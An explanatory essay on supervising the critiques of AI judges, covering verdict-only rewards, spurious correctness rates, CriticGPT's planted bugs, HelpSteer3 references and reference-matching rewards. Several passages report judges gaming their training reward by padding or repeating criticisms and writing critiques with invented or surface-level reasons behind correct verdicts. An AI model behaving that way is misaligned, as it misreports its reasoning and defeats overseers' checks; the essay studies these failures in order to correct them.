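# Supervising the Content of AI Judges' Critiques, Not Only Their Verdicts

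## What a judge's critique is, and what a reward for the verdict alone leaves unchecked

Developers train large language models partly on judgments about which of two responses to a prompt is better. Human annotators used to make most of these judgments, and language models now make many of them. An AI judge is a language model that reads the prompt and both responses, writes a critique that states its reasons, and ends with a verdict on which response is better. Research papers usually call such a judge a generative reward model and its critique a rationale. The older alternative, a scalar reward model, outputs a number and no explanation.

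*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) gives an example. A user writes that a presentation went terribly and that they froze in front of everyone. Response A sympathises and lists a few ways to recover. Response B explains that anxiety about public speaking involves the amygdala and advises more practice. The judge picks A, which matches the label (the preference recorded in the dataset). Its critique praises A's bulleted list for being easy to scan. The reference critique, written by a person or a stronger model for comparison, instead praises A for being empathetic and criticises B as clinical and insensitive.

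When a developer uses a judge to train another model, called the policy, the verdicts become the policy's rewards. In the set-up of Lai and colleagues, the policy answers a prompt and the judge compares the answer with one that another model wrote beforehand. The policy earns +1 if the judge prefers its answer and −1 otherwise, with an automatic −1 for answers that run far too long. The policy never reads the critique, but a bad critique can still matter because the judge may apply the same reasoning to later prompts. A judge that really does choose by bullet points will sometimes prefer a tidy list to a kinder or more accurate paragraph, and thousands of such verdicts would reward the policy for writing lists.

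### The verdict-only reward

Judges need training too, and the usual method rewards them for agreeing with the labels. The verdict-only reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the verdict matches the label} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, spell out what this leaves free. For a given input, a judge produces a critique $r$ and a verdict $v$ with some joint probability $\pi(r, v)$. Its expected reward is the total probability of all outputs that end in the correct verdict $v^*$:

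$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \sum_r \pi(r, v^*) = \pi(v^*).$$

A reward for the verdict alone does not depend on the content of the critique. Two judges that each reach the correct verdict 80% of the time earn the same reward, even if one writes careful critiques and the other invents its reasons.

The effect of rewarding only the verdict depends on the training method, and two methods recur in work on judges. The first, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), is a form of reinforcement learning that compares several sampled outputs for one input. For example, the judge might write eight critiques and verdicts for the same pair of responses. The training program scores each output, then computes its advantage by subtracting the group's average score and, in most versions, dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative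 advantage less likely, while limiting how far the model can move in one step.

Suppose six of the eight verdicts are correct. The average reward is 0.75, so each output with a correct verdict gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each output with an incorrect one gets about −1.73. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as giving every token of an output that output's advantage, so the verdict-only reward also affects the critique. If one of the six correct verdicts rests on a false statement, training reinforces that statement as strongly as it reinforces the good critiques in the group. Training indirectly favours good critiques if they lead to correct verdicts more often than bad ones do, but it does not favour them over bad critiques that also reach correct verdicts.

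If all eight verdicts are correct, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from the example, however much the critiques differ in quality. The same happens when all eight are wrong, a case that Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, single out as a loss of training signal. (They also skip the division by the standard deviation, which changes the size of the advantages and not their sign.)

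Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of outputs for the same input, one preferred and one rejected. Training raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one, measured against the model's starting point. The developer can prepare all the pairs in advance, so DPO takes less compute than methods that sample new outputs throughout training. With only verdict labels, the natural pair for a judge is an output with a correct verdict and one with an incorrect verdict. A set of outputs that all reach the correct verdict yields no pair unless the developer can rank the critiques. About 3,000 of the roughly 8,000 pairs that Sun and colleagues used came from such sets.

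### Why a choice between two responses tests reasoning weakly

Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer has worked well in mathematics, even though it ignores the reasoning that led there. Wang and colleagues (RM-NLHF) argue that this success does not carry over to judges. A mathematics problem may have thousands of plausible answers, so a model that reaches the right one has probably reasoned its way to it, but a judge has only two possible answers and would be right half the time by guessing.

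A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a judge finds the real reason for 60 pairs out of 100 and guesses on the other 40. It gets 80 verdicts right, and 20 of those, a quarter, are luck. If the same model instead solved 60 of 100 problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and guessed at random on the other 40, fewer than one in a thousand of its correct answers would be luck. For this reason, developers of mathematics training sets often drop true-or-false and multiple-choice questions or rewrite them as questions with open answers. Neither option works for pairwise comparisons, because the judge has to choose between two responses.

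To test the contrast, the RM-NLHF team compared solutions and critiques from several models with human or ground-truth references. Correct answers almost never came with invalid solutions on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, but correct verdicts often came with invalid critiques on pairwise comparisons.

The mathematical half of this contrast holds less well on harder problems. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang et al., 2025), people checked older open models' solutions step by step. For the model tested across datasets, the share of correct answers that had flawed solutions rose with the difficulty of the problems. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen et al., 2025) found unsound derivations behind correct answers at rates ranging from 4 in 29 for GPT-5 to 12 in 25 for o4-mini.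 Those rates come from 32 questions chosen as bad cases, which a small baseline model had each answered correctly at least once, but only through unsound reasoning.

Luck probably doesn't explain those failures, because so many answers were possible. Mang and colleagues suspect that the model remembered the answers. They made the baseline model answer without any working and looked at its 64 most likely answers. The correct answer was among them for 83% of the problems where the model's written solution had stated the correct result without deriving it, compared with 63% of the problems where the solution had other kinds of flaw. They acknowledge that this is a correlation, but it is consistent with the model already having the answer and writing a derivation to fit it.

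How flawed a model's reasoning appears also depends on what counts as a flaw. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 reasoning traces (the working that a model writes before its answer) that contained an error but had a correct final answer. It reports a substantive failure in the supporting argument in only two of them. The other errors were in side remarks or abandoned attempts, or were calculation slips that did not affect the conclusion. A strict count of errors would have classed all 24 traces as flawed.

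A wide range of possible answers protects against lucky guesses, but not against recall or other shortcuts. A judge can reach the right verdict through either luck or shortcuts. It chooses between only two answers, so it can often guess correctly, and features such as length and formatting often correlate with human preferences, so a judge that attends only to those features can do better than chance. The closest mathematical equivalent of a judge's task is deciding whether a given proof is correct, which also has two possible answers. On that task, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that models did very well when they only had to guess, and significantly worse when they had to justify their answers in detail.

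### How often correct verdicts come with flawed critiques

Lai and colleagues call a correct verdict with an unsound critique "spurious correctness", and they measure it as a share of correct verdicts:

$$\text{spurious correctness} = \frac{\text{correct verdicts with a flawed critique}}{\text{all correct verdicts}}.$$

The RM-NLHF paper uses the same denominator. On HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences with written human critiques, it reports rates of 26.10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.62% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.24% for a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1, a model trained specifically to judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded all the critiques, including its own, by comparing each with the human one. The version of this comparison that counts only decisive points agreed with human labels on 92% of the 49 critiques checked by hand.

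The R-Align figures on the same dataset cover more judges and spread much further.

| Judge | Verdict accuracy | Correct verdicts with a flawed critique |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 76.0% | 11.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (chat) | 75.9% | 24.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 76.5% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% |
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% |

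Gemini 3 Pro's score is the highest but also the least reliable, because the model wrote the reference critiques, by merging comments from several human annotators, and then graded every judge against them, including itself. A human check of 53 critiques supported its grading (an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.90), but all 53 came from Qwen3-14B, so we don't know from this check whether Gemini 3 Pro favours its own critiques. GPT-5's score is better evidence that a strong judge can score low, since GPT-5 had no part in writing the references or grading the judges.

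Gemini 2.5 Pro has a rate of 26.10% in one paper and 12.4% in the other. Both used the same dataset, so most of the gap probably comes from the different references and grading rules. Any single rate is probably accurate only to within a factor of two or so, and comparisons within one paper seem more reliable. All of these judges also predate the models of late 2026. Stronger models in the R-Align results tend to have lower rates, which suggests that the best current judges do better, though how much better is unclear. Extra reasoning before the verdict usually lowered the rate too, but the thinking version of DeepSeek-V3.2 had a higher rate than the non-thinking version on all three benchmarks.

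Random guessing alone does not explain these numbers. A judge that either finds the reason or guesses at random would be right by luck about as often as it is wrong. RRM-32B is wrong on 25.3% of pairs, so lucky guesses would make up about a third of its correct verdicts, but the measured rate is 59%. Qwen3-14B has nearly the same accuracy, yet its rate is 19 points lower. Something other than random guessing must separate the two, either a heavier reliance on surface features or critiques that give reasons the reference lacks.

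*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a judge relying on surface features. A user asks for advertisements for a product named "Tips", with a length limit of 100. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both preferred response B, as did the human expert. The expert had listed four points, including that response A never names the product and exceeds the limit. The critique from o3 matched three of these points, but the one from o3-mini matched none. It praised B's emoji and gave B credit for a heading that gave the length as under 100 characters, without counting them. The paper calls this pattern "deceptive alignment". Elsewhere in AI safety, that term means a model hiding its real goals from its developers, but o3-mini need not have intended to deceive anyone to produce this critique.

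Verdict-only training can increase spurious correctness. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with the verdict-only reward, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but its rate of spurious correctness also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. That rate rose by about nine points on each of their two other benchmarks. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, the changes were slight and went in both directions. Neither model's critiques clearly improved along with its verdicts.

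### Three questions about a critique

All of these rates measure agreement with a reference, but Sun and colleagues point out that a critique may differ from the reference and still be valid, or resemble it while relying on unsupported claims. It helps to ask three questions separately.

A critique can be false even when its verdict is right. In an example from the RM-NLHF paper, a judge correctly prefers one of two answers about the causes of the French Revolution but writes that both are factually correct. According to the human critique, the losing answer contains historical inaccuracies. The judge's statement is false, and a grader who knew the relevant facts could catch the error without a reference critique.

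A critique can consist entirely of true statements and still not support the verdict. It can leave out the difference that matters, or even make a better case for the response that the judge rejected. The critique that praised the bulleted list was true, because response A did contain one, but the list was a poor reason to prefer A as an answer to someone in distress.

A judge's critique may not have produced its verdict, even though the critique is written first. A judge might favour response A because it came first in the prompt, and then write a sensible paragraph about empathy. That paragraph could be true and support the verdict, yet give no indication of how the judge will choose next time. Testing whether the critique affects the verdict requires changing the critique and seeing whether the verdict changes with it.

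## Collecting human reference critiques

Developers need reference critiques to compare a judge's critiques against. The obvious source is people who review a response and write down what is wrong with it, but they often miss flaws. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh et al., 2022), OpenAI's contractors wrote summaries that each contained a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw, and recorded what the flaw was. Other contractors reviewed the summaries and were asked to take enough time to catch everything in at least 90% of cases, but they found the recorded flaw only 27% of the time. They found it 45% of the time when a model offered them up to eight critiques to choose from.

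The planted flaws were a side experiment. For the main dataset, contractors read a passage and several model-written summaries of some aspect of it, then wrote critiques of each summary. In one example, a story mentions "Minecraft Steve", the summary describes its setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that the setting is a video game. Each critique had to be specific and cover a single issue, so "This answer could be better" was not allowed. Contractors also marked each critique as minor, medium, major or critical, with each level meant to be about twice as severe as the one below. The training data included about 15,000 critique tasks on these summaries and about 42,000 judgments of whether a model's critique was helpful.

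Saunders and colleagues trained their model to imitate the human critiques and used no reinforcement learning. Raters found the model's critiques helpful less often than human ones. But the raters' judgments were an uncertain standard, since they agreed with each other on only about 75% of comparisons between critiques. A rater who doesn't know whether an answer is good may be unable to tell a misleading critique of a good answer from a good critique of a bad one. Planting a flaw in the answer solves this for at least one point, because whoever planted it knows it is there.

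### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

Two years later, OpenAI built a much more ambitious project around planted flaws. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that takes a question and code written to answer it, and writes comments on what is wrong with the code.

First, a contractor received a question and a Python answer from ChatGPT's training data and edited the code to introduce a subtle bug. In one example, the edit made a function that should return a list of *n* separate empty lists return *n* references to the same list, so changing one changes them all. The contractor then described the bug as if they had caught it while reviewing someone else's code.

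The contractor also had to check that the bug was hard to find. They ran an existing AI critic on the code three times, and at least one critique had to miss the bug. If all three caught it, the contractor tried a trickier bug. OpenAI did not enforce this rule strictly, but the rule made the bugs noticeably subtler for both the research team and AI critics. The team twice replaced the critic with a newer one during the project, so contractors wrote some bugs to get past ChatGPT and others to get past an early version of CriticGPT.

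Next, the same contractor compared four critiques of the altered code side by side. Three came from models and the fourth was the contractor's own description of the bug, which served as the reference. They rated each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions:

- whether it pointed out the inserted bug
- whether it missed any other clear and severe problems
- whether it contained a nitpick
- whether it contained an invented problem
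- how concise it was
- how good it was overall, relative to the others

Contractors tended to rate their own descriptions more generously than independent raters did, although they sometimes preferred a model's critique. More experienced reviewers rechecked the ratings on 14% of the median contractor's tasks.

OpenAI then trained a reward model to predict the overall rankings, and trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. It used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning method that GRPO is based on. The reference critique therefore affected training only through the human rankings. Raters used it to see what to look for, and the reward model had one more critique to rank. More recent methods score a judge's critique directly against the reference.

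The dataset was fairly small. Dividing the total lengths that the paper reports by the average lengths gives about 7,300 altered pieces of code and about 5,700 unaltered ones. (The text says that the large majority of the training data came from altered code, which is hard to square with those figures.)

### What the planted bugs achieved

To compare CriticGPT with people, OpenAI asked contractors from the same pool to write critiques of code. They reported a median of five years of Python experience. They could run the code and consult manuals, and took a median of about 50 minutes per critique.

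Raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to the human one in 63% of cases on natural errors, which are mistakes that ChatGPT had made and an earlier reviewer had caught. They preferred it more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs, and CriticGPT caught substantially more of those bugs than the contractors did. OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), also reports 63% on natural errors, but for a comparison between CriticGPT and ChatGPT.

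McAleese and colleagues say the contractors did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, then because they lacked knowledge of particular Python libraries, and then because the bugs were difficult. Some people could surely have done better than these ordinary paid reviewers. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques overall even though it invented problems much more often than people did, so a preferred critique is not necessarily a more accurate one. People who edited CriticGPT's drafts wrote more comprehensive critiques than people working alone, with fewer invented problems than CriticGPT alone.

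Another test used ChatGPT answers that a human reviewer had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the 24% covers only answers where CriticGPT reported a problem. Even so, it suggests that careful human labels contain many errors of omission.

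Raters agreed with each other more when they knew about a specific bug. Among the questions for which the paper compares agreement, they agreed most on whether a critique caught the known bug. When they compared critiques of ordinary low-rated code without a known bug, they often disagreed about which was better. Some of this difference may come from the severity of the bugs rather than from the reference, because inserted bugs were more severe than natural ones and raters probably agree more easily about severe bugs.

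OpenAI also trained critics without any altered code, and they did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs. The researchers suspect that disagreements among raters led to a worse reward model and, in turn, a worse critic. This comparison is the paper's best evidence for inserting bugs, but it relies on automated ratings by GPT-4, because the results were so poor that the team did not pay for human ratings.

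CriticGPT examines one answer and advises the person reviewing it, but it gives no verdict of its own, so it is not a judge in the full sense. OpenAI came closest to testing a verdict in an experiment with difficult programming problems. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick which of two solutions passed the tests, without running any code. Critiques from an early version of the critic made no significant difference to their accuracy. The researchers had sampled many solutions to each problem to find suitable pairs, and had used far less computation on the critiques. A critic that does well on inserted bugs may therefore still not help with a hard choice between two answers.

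### Coverage and invented problems

Coverage is the share of important points that a critique mentions, and precision is the share of its claims that are correct. Longer critiques tend to have better coverage and worse precision, since each extra comment may identify a real bug or report one that doesn't exist. McAleese and colleagues found the same pattern across models. Those that caught more real bugs also reported more that didn't exist.

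Reinforcement learning alone made CriticGPT cautious. It made fewer false claims than ChatGPT, but on natural errors it could also be less comprehensive. OpenAI therefore added a search that runs each time CriticGPT writes a critique. CriticGPT attaches each comment to a quoted passage of code, and the search forces it to keep opening new quotations, as follows:

1. CriticGPT writes four versions of the start of a critique.
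2. The reward model scores them and keeps the best two.
3. CriticGPT extends each of the two with at least one more comment, in four different ways, which gives eight new critiques.
4. The reward model again keeps the best two, and the cycle repeats until there have been four rounds of writing.

This produces 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques. The program then picks the one with the highest value of

$$r + \lambda h,$$

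where $r$ is the reward model's score, $h$ is the number of quoted passages with comments, and $\lambda$ is a bonus for each one.

Suppose one critique has a score of 2.0 and two comments, and another has a score of 1.7 and four. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the totals are 2.2 and 2.1, so the shorter critique ranks higher. With $\lambda = 0.2$, they are 2.4 and 2.5, so the longer one does. OpenAI tried four values of $\lambda$, which gave averages of two, three, four and five comments, and used the value that averaged four comments for most of its results. An operator can change $\lambda$ without retraining the model.

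OpenAI did not determine which setting is best for training other models, because each setting would have needed its own expensive round of data collection. The best setting probably also depends on who uses the critique. A programmer loses a few minutes checking an invented bug, but a judge that invents a fault in one response may then choose the other, so a setting that suits a human reader could be too permissive for a judge.

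### Preference data with written reasons

Inserting bugs works well for code, where people can usually tell whether a fault is real. For tasks like writing a condolence letter or planning a trip, developers have relied more on preference datasets in which annotators explain their choices. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 is the most widely used of these in work on judges' critiques, and Lai and colleagues measured spurious correctness on it.

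*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected feedback to train models that review and edit responses, not to train judges. Annotators saw a conversation and two responses from different models, and wrote 50 to 250 words about each response, starting with a fixed phrase that rated it from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful". They could look at both responses before finishing, which kept them from being too harsh about small problems. They could search the internet to check facts but could not use language models. More than 7,000 people in over 80 countries took part, and those working on science and code needed relevant degrees or work experience.

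A companion paper, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), covers the comparisons between responses. Annotators rated each pair on a scale from −3 (response 1 is much better) to +3 (response 2 is much better), with no zero, and justified the rating in 10 to 50 words. The dataset contains 40,476 comparisons.

For HelpSteer3, three to five people annotated each item, and the team kept the three whose ratings were closest together. If four annotators gave +2, +2, +1 and −2, the team would drop the −2 and the reason given for it, then average the other three ratings and round to get a label of +2. If the three closest ratings still differed by more than two points, they dropped the whole item. They filtered the feedback data in a similar way. The team say they removed outliers because those in the early feedback they inspected tended to be mistaken. They kept three people's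 feedback rather than one person's because annotators who agree on how good a response is may still notice different faults in it.

### Turning free text into lists

Paragraphs are hard to compare with each other, so several teams break reference critiques into separate points. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 to turn HelpSteer3's comments into checklists. They gave it the conversation, both responses and everything the annotators had written, and told it to keep only specific problems with evidence in the text, merge duplicates, and discard vague remarks, praise and statements that contradicted each other. GPT-5 could add detail to an annotator's point but not introduce new points.

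The team then kept only items with three to seven points, because very short or very long lists often came from poor feedback. The resulting benchmark, HelpSteer3-Atomic, has 1,000 comparisons split equally between general, science, code and multilingual tasks, with an average of 4.4 points per comparison. For training, the team converted the rest of HelpSteer3 in the same way.

The researchers checked 93 of the lists by hand and found that they faithfully reflected the annotators' comments, but the comments themselves can be doubtful. In one of the paper's examples, a user says that "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted that Margaret Thatcher had hypnotised him. Response 1 suggests the user means Geoffrey Howe, who may have called himself "mesmerized", and explains that this would be a metaphor, not a claim of hypnosis. The reference list faults response 1 for leaving the user's hypnosis claim unanswered,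 which seems harsh given that explanation. GPT-5 also discarded an annotator's correct remark that the response had named the right man, because another annotator had said the opposite.

Keeping only problems also leaves strengths out of the references. In the example of the user who froze during a presentation, a reference in this format could include the point that response B is clinical, but not that response A is empathetic. If a judge gave A's empathy as its reason, that reason would match the reference only if the grader treated the two points as equivalent. The minimum of three points also removes comparisons decided by a single fault, such as one wrong answer to a factual question.

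The same team built a second benchmark, CW-Atomic, for creative writing. The prompts came from online logs and asked for stories, essays, film reviews and popular science articles, and the responses came from both people and models. Three annotators worked on each pair independently. They gave a verdict, a short rationale, and at least two strengths and two weaknesses for each response, all with evidence from the text where possible. Gemini 3 Flash then merged their points and removed the vague ones. Of the 350 original pairs, 207 remained after the team removed those on which annotators disagreed, a loss of 41%. (An appendix says instead that reviewers resolved the disagreements. Perhaps both happened, with reviewers settling smaller differences.)

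Annotators were instructed to judge the writing and not its factual accuracy, but in one published example the main complaint about a response is that it wrongly describes a device called Oz as a professor. Objecting to such a mistake is reasonable, but it means the references don't always follow the stated criteria.

### Choosing what to collect

Inserted faults give the most reliable references, but they are a biased sample of the faults that occur naturally. The version of CriticGPT without the search learned to omit many kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Natural faults are the ones a judge will encounter, but reviewers have to find them first, which can be slow, as the 50-minute median shows. Someone who inserts a bug already knows what the critique should say, although making the bug subtle also takes time, and McAleese and colleagues don't report how much. A mixture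 seems best, with natural faults making up most of the test set even if inserted ones dominate the training data.

Inserting errors also helps with judges that compare two responses, because the original response and its altered copy form a pair for which the developer knows both the correct verdict and the reason for it. RM-Bench, a test set for reward models, already contains such pairs for its chat questions. *HelpSteer3-Preference* describes how its creators inserted errors into good responses, sometimes by changing a single word, and how people verified the results. However, the original may have faults of its own, so a judge that reports one isn't necessarily wrong. Inserted errors are also of little use for assessing choices of tone or emphasis, where neither response contains a mistake.

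Annotators can write free text or lists. Free text is natural to write and keeps the connections between points, but someone must split it into points later, and every way of splitting it loses something. Wang and colleagues argue that lists add no burden beyond organising reasons that annotators would give anyway. That is plausible compared with HelpSteer3's long feedback, but writing eight or more points with evidence is clearly more work than writing a justification of 10 to 50 words. If annotators do write lists, it makes sense to ask for severity ratings too, as Saunders and colleagues did. HelpSteer3-Atomic has no such ratings, so nothing in its lists marks a fabricated fact as more serious than an irrelevant aside.

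Several annotators find more than one does, though it is hard to know how much more. If each person had a 27% chance of finding a given flaw, as in the summary experiment, and their chances were independent, three people would find it 61% of the time:

$$1 - (1 - 0.27)^3 \approx 0.61.$$

Five people together would find a given flaw 79% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because people tend to miss the same hard flaws. Even a reference that combines three people's comments is likely to be incomplete.

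Giving annotators an AI critic would raise coverage more cheaply, but the references would contain a lot of the model's writing. In the summary experiment, contractors edited only 15% of the model critiques they used. If the critic resembles the judge being trained, the judge would be rewarded partly for agreeing with a similar model, including about mistakes they share. HelpSteer3 avoids this by banning language models, but its annotators miss more faults as a result. As a compromise, annotators could write their own points before seeing the model's suggestions, and record where each point came from.

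Filtering out disagreement removes real differences of opinion as well as mistakes. *HelpSteer2* (2024), the earlier NVIDIA dataset that introduced the two-point limit, acknowledges this and presents the limit as a balance between noise and the amount of data retained. The filter also makes the data look more consistent than the annotators were. HelpSteer3 reports a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, but this was measured after the team had removed the outliers and the most disputed items.

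The loss matters most for creative writing, which lost 41% of its pairs. Three annotators agreed on each remaining pair, so a judge may do well on these without being good at close calls. For training, it would be better to keep many of the disputed pairs and store each annotator's verdict with that annotator's reasons. One reader may prefer a story for its restraint while another finds it dull, and a judge could learn to give a sound critique for either verdict. Merging their comments into one list would produce a reference that contradicts itself.

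## Rewarding agreement with a reference critique

A developer who has reference critiques can use them to reward a judge during training. A grader, which is the model or program that scores critiques, compares each of the judge's critiques with the reference and turns the result into a reward. Having the reference makes grading much easier. On the 49 critiques that Wang and colleagues checked by hand for RM-NLHF, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with human labels 92% of the time with a reference and 73% without one.

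Three methods from early 2026 compare the judge's critique with the reference in different ways. RationaleRM, from the team that built HelpSteer3-Atomic, matches the judge's reasons with the human reasons one by one and gives more credit when the matching reasons come early. RM-NLHF considers only decisive arguments, and weighs how many of them the judge found against how many it listed. R-Align uses a yes-or-no check of whether the judge found the deciding factor. All three reward the critique only when the verdict is also correct.

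### Matching reasons one to one

The "Tips" advertisements show how the scoring works. The human expert, who preferred response B, made four points:

1. Response A never names the product.
2. Response A uses hashtags, which don't suit advertisements.
3. Response A exceeds the length limit.
4. Response B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

The last point counts against the response the expert preferred, so a judge that looks for faults only in the rejected response cannot match the whole list.

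For RationaleRM, Wang and colleagues have the judge list specific reasons in order of importance before it gives its verdict. The grader then scores each human point from 0 to 1 by how fully one of the judge's reasons covers it. A point gets 1 if a reason identifies the same fault with the same details, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 if the reason covers only part of it, and 0 if the reason is vague or contradicts it. OpenAI's o3 matched every point except the one about hashtags, so it scored 3 out of 4.

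Without a further rule, one broad reason could earn credit several times. "Response A ignores the instructions" arguably covers the missing name and the excess length, and a lenient grader might count it towards the hashtags too. At 0.5 for each, that single sentence would earn 1.5 points out of 4 without identifying any fault. RationaleRM therefore lets each reason match at most one human point, and each human point match at most one reason. The total score is

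$$S = \max_{\pi} \sum_{(i,j) \in \pi} s_{ij},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the grader's score for human point $i$ and the judge's reason $j$, and $\pi$ is any set of pairs that uses no point and no reason twice. The broad reason can now earn only 0.5. If the judge adds a second reason, that response A never mentions "Tips", the best pairing gives that reason 1 for the missing name and leaves the broad one with 0.5 for the length. Repetition doesn't help either, because a second copy of a reason has nothing left to match.

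The instruction to score vague reasons at 0 serves part of the same purpose, but language models don't follow such instructions perfectly, so the matching rule is a useful backstop. The rule has a small flaw in practice, because the published prompt has the grader report only the best match for each human point. If two points have the same best match, the program has to drop one of them, even when another of the judge's reasons would have matched the dropped point almost as well. When Li and colleagues adapted the method to evaluate critiques, they avoided this problem by having the grader score every possible pair and computing the best pairing in code.

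### Order and length

Dividing $S$ by the number of human points gives the judge's coverage, and RationaleRM's tests report the average of this score. For training, Wang and colleagues use average precision, a measure from information retrieval that rewards a search engine for putting relevant results near the top. With $n$ human points,

$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k} P@k \cdot I(k),$$

where $I(k)$ is 1 if the judge's $k$-th reason matches a human point and 0 otherwise, and $P@k$ is the share of the first $k$ reasons that match.

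Suppose a judge gives five reasons for the "Tips" verdict and three of them match, at ranks 1, 2 and 4. The values of $P@k$ at those ranks are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, so

$$\text{AP} = \frac{1 + 1 + 0.75}{4} \approx 0.69.$$

If the same three reasons come at ranks 3, 4 and 5, after two that match nothing, the score falls to

$$\text{AP} = \frac{1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5}{4} \approx 0.36.$$

F1 ignores order. Precision is 3/5 and recall (coverage) is 3/4 in both cases, so

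$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.6 \times 0.75}{0.6 + 0.75} \approx 0.67.$$

Average precision therefore gives much less credit to a judge that lists the emoji first and the missing product name third. That seems right, since the judge is supposed to put its most important reasons first. However, the human lists don't rate severity, so the reward depends on whether a matching reason comes early, not which one. A judge that starts with the hashtags gets the same reward as one that starts with the missing name.

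Average precision also differs from F1 in how it treats long lists, as a few possible critiques of the "Tips" pair show.

| Judge's list | F1 | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| 2 reasons, both matching | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 5 reasons, matches at ranks 1, 2 and 4 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| 5 reasons, matches at ranks 3, 4 and 5 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| 20 reasons, matches at ranks 1, 2 and 4 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

A reason added at the end of the list raises average precision if it matches and doesn't lower it otherwise. A judge trained this way has some incentive to keep adding reasons, and RationaleRM doesn't limit their number during training. This shouldn't distort the test results, because every judge has to give the same number of reasons during testing, such as five.

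### Counting only decisive arguments

In RM-NLHF, Wang and colleagues chose F1 after trying recall. When they rewarded recall, the judge learned to list too many points, and its benchmark results got worse while its training reward rose. F1 discourages listing too many points, but in longer training runs the judge learned to raise its reward by repeating the same criticism. The grader now checks for repetition first and gives a repetitive critique a score of 0.

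The grader also leaves out minor points, counting only arguments strong enough to justify the verdict on their own. If the human critique identifies a fatal error, such as a critical factual mistake or a harmful statement, the grader treats that error as the only human argument. A judge's argument matches a human argument if it makes the same point about the same response, and it can match only once. The critique gets the full reward if its F1 is above 0.5 and nothing otherwise. If all four "Tips" points count as decisive, a judge that makes five arguments passes with three matches (F1 of 0.67) and fails with two (0.44).

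Under this threshold, a judge can find the fatal error and still earn nothing. If it also gives two other arguments that the grader considers decisive, its recall is 1 and its precision is 1/3, so its F1 is exactly 0.5 and it gets no reward. With one extra argument, its F1 would be 0.67 and it would get the full reward. The threshold encourages the judge to focus on the main fault, but it is harsh if the extra arguments are true. A language model counts the arguments, so the real cut-off is probably less exact than the arithmetic.

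### Checking for the deciding factor

In R-Align, Lai and colleagues replace the counting with a single grade of "correct" or "incorrect". Their grader lists the factors that decided the comparison in the reference critique, then checks whether the judge's critique explicitly identifies them. A critique fails if it cites a response's tone when the reference cites a mathematical error, if it only says that one response is more detailed, or if it contains a made-up reason.

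This suits comparisons that depend on a single fault, which HelpSteer3-Atomic leaves out. It suits the "Tips" pair less well, because the grader would have to judge which of the expert's points were decisive. If it chose the missing name and the length limit, o3 would pass and o3-mini would fail.

A yes-or-no answer also gives the judge less to learn from. A critique that finds only the deciding factor gets the same reward as one that also finds four other real faults, so the judge gets nothing extra for looking further. There is also no direct penalty for length. A judge that lists every difference it can think of has a good chance of including the deciding factor, and it passes unless the grader catches it making something up.

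### Stretching a few human critiques over many pairs

Most preference data has labels but no critiques. Of the 164,062 training pairs for RM-NLHF, only the 36,255 from HelpSteer3 (22%) had human critiques. In a smaller experiment, Wang and colleagues rewarded critiques where they had a human reference and only verdicts elsewhere. This worked worse than rewarding only verdicts throughout, so they needed a way to score critiques that have no reference.

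Their solution was to train a second grader, which they call MetaRM. It starts from the same model as the judge, with the last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. It reads the prompt, both responses and the judge's critique, and predicts the reward that a comparison with a human critique would have produced. To prepare it, the team sampled eight critiques for each HelpSteer3 prompt, scored them against the human critiques, and trained MetaRM to predict the results. Each step of the judge's own training then goes as follows:

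1. The judge writes critiques for pairs with and without human references.
2. The F1 grader scores the critiques that have a human reference.
3. MetaRM trains on these new scores.
4. The updated MetaRM scores the critiques that have no reference.
5. The judge trains on both sets of scores.

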